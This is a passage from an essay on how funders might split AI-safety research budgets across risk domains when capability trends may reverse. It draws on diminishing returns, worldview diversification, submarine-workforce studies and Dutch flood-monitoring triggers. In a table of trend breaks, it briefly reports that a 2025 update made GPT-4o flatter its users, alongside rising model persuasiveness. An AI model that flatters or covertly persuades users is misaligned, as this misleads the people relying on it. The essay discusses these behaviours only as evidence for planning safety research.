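| 0% | 100–0 | 80–20 |
| 10% | 100–0 | 75–25 |
| 30% | 100–0 | 65–35 |
| 50% | 100–0 | 55–45 |
| 60% | Any split | 50–50 |
| 80% | 0–100 | 40–60 |

With linear returns, the funder ignores the risk of reversal until its probability passes 60%, then moves the whole budget. The funder adjusts more gradually with logarithmic returns, moving only 5% of the budget for a ten-point change in that probability.

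The harm from a poor split can be expressed as an equivalent cut in the whole budget. Choosing 65–35 instead of 80–20 is equivalent to a 5% cut if the trend holds, while choosing 80–20 instead of 65–35 is equivalent to a 28% cut if it reverses. Averaged over both possibilities, 80–20 is worse by about 6%, which is too small a difference to justify months of argument. Nearly abandoning a domain is a much bigger mistake, since a 95–5 split is worse than 65–35 by the equivalent of 35% of the budget.

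These results depend on logarithmic returns, an assumption Cotton-Barratt defends in *Areas of endeavour* for fields with many separate problems. If some problems are ten or a hundred times harder than others, and the hard ones aren't especially valuable, each new batch of solutions takes several times as many resources as the last for about the same benefit. He warns that the pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Research on safeguards against persuasion is near its beginning, so the model's percentages are least reliable there. The formula also gives the absurd result that an empty domain is infinitely bad.

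The split applies to all funders' combined spending. Suppose other funders already spend $90 million on A and $10 million on B. The next dollar does nearly five times as much good in B (3.5/10 against 6.5/90). A small funder should give everything to B, even though A is growing faster and should get most of the total spending.

Some planners would object that nobody knows the probability of reversal. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, a method that tests a plan against hundreds of plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. With only two futures, a simple version is to choose the split with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the ideal split for whichever future arrives. With logarithmic returns, this split is about 55–45, and the loss is never more than the equivalent of 12% of the budget. Someone who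 thought reversal almost as likely as not would choose the same split, so planning without a probability means acting quite pessimistically about the trend.

### Keeping a team through quiet years

The model assumes that money can move between domains instantly. People can't move that fast. Suppose it takes two years to rebuild a closed research team and six months to expand a small core team to full size. The core costs $1 million a year, and if the domain became dangerous, a full team would prevent $10 million of harm a year. Keeping the core would then make the full team available 18 months sooner, preventing an additional $15 million of harm.

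A 30% chance of reversal spread over three years is about 11% a year, so the core prevents about $1.7 million of harm a year on average and is worth its cost. If the core shortened the rebuilding by only six months, it would prevent less than $0.6 million and the funder should close it. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much faster a team can grow from a core. A core could save a lot of time if its few members know the methods, hold the data and have agreements to test unreleased models, but it might save very little if they only read the literature.

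Military planners have studied this problem with much better data. In 2007 the US Navy faced its first period without a nuclear submarine to design. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) compared keeping extra designers with letting the workforce shrink and rebuilding it later, and found that keeping them was cheaper. The least expensive option was to keep at least about 800 designers and engineers at one shipyard and 1,050 at the other, including those needed for remaining work. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) also advised keeping a core of designers through periods of low demand.

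The Navy planned to start a new class of submarine in 2014, so it knew it would need its designers again, but nobody knows whether a quiet AI risk domain will become urgent. The submarine studies support keeping a core staff when skills are slow to rebuild, but they don't show how large an AI team should be.

Schank and colleagues also note that work that keeps spare designers' skills sharp is hard to find. Improving existing submarines or designing ones that the Navy might never build would help, but perhaps not enough. They therefore preferred to start the next design five years early and stretch it from 15 years to 20. Persuasion researchers could do something similar by starting a long, slow study now, such as following the same volunteers for several years to learn whether repeated conversations with chatbots have a lasting effect on opinion.

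### Diversification as a funding rule

Some large funders diversify on principle. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the ITN framework, defended the practice in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about facts and values that favours one kind of giving, such as preventing global catastrophes or helping farm animals. His foundation gave substantial money to causes favoured by each worldview it found highly plausible.

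He guessed that in many causes, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much good. If there were ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, a tenth of the budget might do 1 unit of good in an ordinary cause and 5 in the best one. Spending everything on the best cause would then achieve 10 units, while spreading the money equally would achieve 5 + 9 = 14. Concentrating the money would do more good only if the best cause were more than nine times as good as each of the others.

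Karnofsky accepts that diversification loses its advantage when one option is better by orders of magnitude. People who give full weight to future generations may think that preventing human extinction is that much better, and for them diminishing returns won't justify an equal split. But Karnofsky doubts that anyone should be so confident, partly because intelligent people who know the arguments for each worldview still reject it.

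He also argues from fairness. If people with different values had to agree on how to spend money before they knew which of them would have it, they might promise that whoever became richest would support everyone's main concerns up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, a rich person who put only a tenth of the money into a favourite cause would still achieve half as much there as by spending all of it there, while the others would gain a great deal. This is a good reason for a government, which spends on behalf of people with many different values, to protect citizens from both sycophancy and pandemics. It is a weaker reason for a private donor, who has made no such promise.

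Individual organisations don't each need to diversify. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal for testing AI policies by computer simulation, suggests that a group of think tanks might cope with shocks because, whatever the shock, some of them happen to have prepared for it. Specialists can hedge collectively, but only if they specialise in different things. The proposal also warns that think tanks that base their plans on the same simulation could all fail together. Funders who all follow the same chart of AI hacking ability could fail together too.

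### Trend breaks since 2023

Several sudden changes since 2023 would have punished one policy more than the other.

| What changed | Policy it punished more |
|---|---|
| 2024: researchers find no measurable effect of AI fakes on election results | Following the alarm of 2023 |
| Late 2024 onwards: new training methods speed up progress in programming and autonomy | Hedging |
| August 2024 to March 2025: GPT-4o becomes 3.5 points more persuasive | Following |
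| April 2025: an update makes GPT-4o flatter its users | Following |
| 2025: models match virologists on a written test, but novices get no measurable help in the laboratory | Following test scores |
| By 2026: the estimated doubling time for hacking tasks falls from 8 months to 4.7 | Hedging |

The changes in GPT-4o's persuasiveness and flattery are the clearest cases against following the fastest trend, because no growth trend predicted either. A funder that had closed its persuasion team because larger models were only slowly becoming more persuasive would have missed the change in persuasiveness. One that funded work only on fast-growing capabilities would have had nobody testing for flattery.

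The hacking revision is the clearest case against hedging, because money spread over slower-growing domains would have been more useful in hacking. But the revision would also have hurt someone who followed the fastest trend and trusted the earlier estimate. If models had to improve eightfold to reach a threshold, that person would have expected 24 months to prepare and had only 14.

The election and biology cases are weaker evidence. Nobody had measured how fast disinformation capabilities were growing in 2023, so funders who concentrated on disinformation were following public alarm. Extra spending on biology may still prove wise if newer models help novices more than earlier ones did.

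Most of these cases favour hedging, but they aren't equally important, and it is easy to pick such examples afterwards. The most serious incidents of 2026 came from hacking and autonomy, the domains that someone following the fastest trend would have chosen. In the model, a reversal means that the fastest measured trend slows down and loses its lead, which didn't happen in any of these cases. Three years is too short a record to rule out such a reversal. Even if the chance of one were 30% every year, there would be a 34% chance of three years without one.

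### Rules for a mixed policy

A funder can spend most of its money on the fastest-growing capabilities and still protect itself in case the trend reverses. The simplest protection is to fund a minimal testing team in every domain. If these teams take a tenth of the budget, the funder can waste at most that tenth on them.

The teams should spend their time testing new models rather than extending old trend lines, because an early danger often has a different cause from a late one. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change, where large effects within a decade would probably come from unforeseen feedback rather than gradual warming. Similarly, if AI persuasion becomes dangerous next year, the cause will probably be a new training method rather than a gradual increase in model size. The teams would detect the change by running the same persuasion test on every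 major release.

Funders also need to decide in advance what will make them move money. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, developed a method for this from Dutch flood planning. They work backwards from the point where existing defences will fail and subtract the time needed to build new ones, which gives the latest safe moment to decide. For a capability that doubles every $D$ months and a safeguard that takes $L$ months to build, work has to start when capability reaches

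$$X_{\text{trigger}} = X^{*} \cdot 2^{-L/D}$$

where $X^{*}$ is the danger threshold. If the safeguard takes a year and capability doubles every four months, the trigger is one-eighth of the threshold. But if growth then speeds up to a doubling every three months, the safeguard will be three months late. Setting the trigger at one-sixteenth would prevent this, at the cost of starting four months too early if growth doesn't speed up.

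Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish between monitoring an outside cause, such as sea level, and monitoring results, such as flood damage. Causes usually give an earlier and clearer signal, but results are more convincing to the people who have to act. In AI, test scores are like sea level and real incidents are like flood damage. A funder could pay for further research as soon as test scores jump, but require stronger evidence before moving a large part of its budget. Dutch planners took a similar approach when they saw signs that the sea might rise faster than they had assumed, commissioning more research without changing the building schedule.

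Mengesha points out that false alarms from triggers damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up. Secrecy makes missed signals more likely, because a developer may have a dangerous model for months before anyone outside can test it. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* warns that when everyone keeps information secret, a trigger may go off only when it is already time to react. Testing teams therefore need access to models before release.

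Developers mostly set their own triggers separately for each type of hazard. Mengesha gives the example of a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biological laboratory, for which existing policies have no explicit trigger. He proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would record what they would do in such situations and what resources they would commit. Funders could add their plans, so each would know whether anyone else intended to pay for an emergency expansion.

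Safeguards that work in several domains reduce the need to guess which trend will last. In the linear version of the model, a dollar spent on A does 6.5 units of good on average. A shared safeguard that is 70% as effective as a specialised one in both domains does 7 units, whether the trend holds or reverses. One example is protecting a model's parameters from theft, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards against both weapons and hacking. Several research areas that O'Brien and colleagues found important but too large for a small grant also work across domains, including access control and supply-chain security. However, an attacker who defeats a shared safeguard defeats it in every domain at once.

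Regular reviews are useful even when no trigger has gone off. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) advises policymakers to keep collecting information about what AI can do and to expect abrupt changes that spread quickly to connected systems. If capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews but less than threefold between half-yearly ones. Most reviews should still lead to only small budget changes, since in the model a ten-point change in the chance of reversal justifies moving only 5% of the budget.

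A review should also let funders close teams, or the list of minimum teams can only grow. If a team would take two years to rebuild, a funder can close it fairly safely when the capability it covers wouldn't become dangerous within two years even at the fastest growth rate so far. At that rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, the capability would have to be about a hundred times below its threshold. This test doesn't work for persuasion, which has no agreed threshold and can rise suddenly, so a persuasion team should stay open for now.
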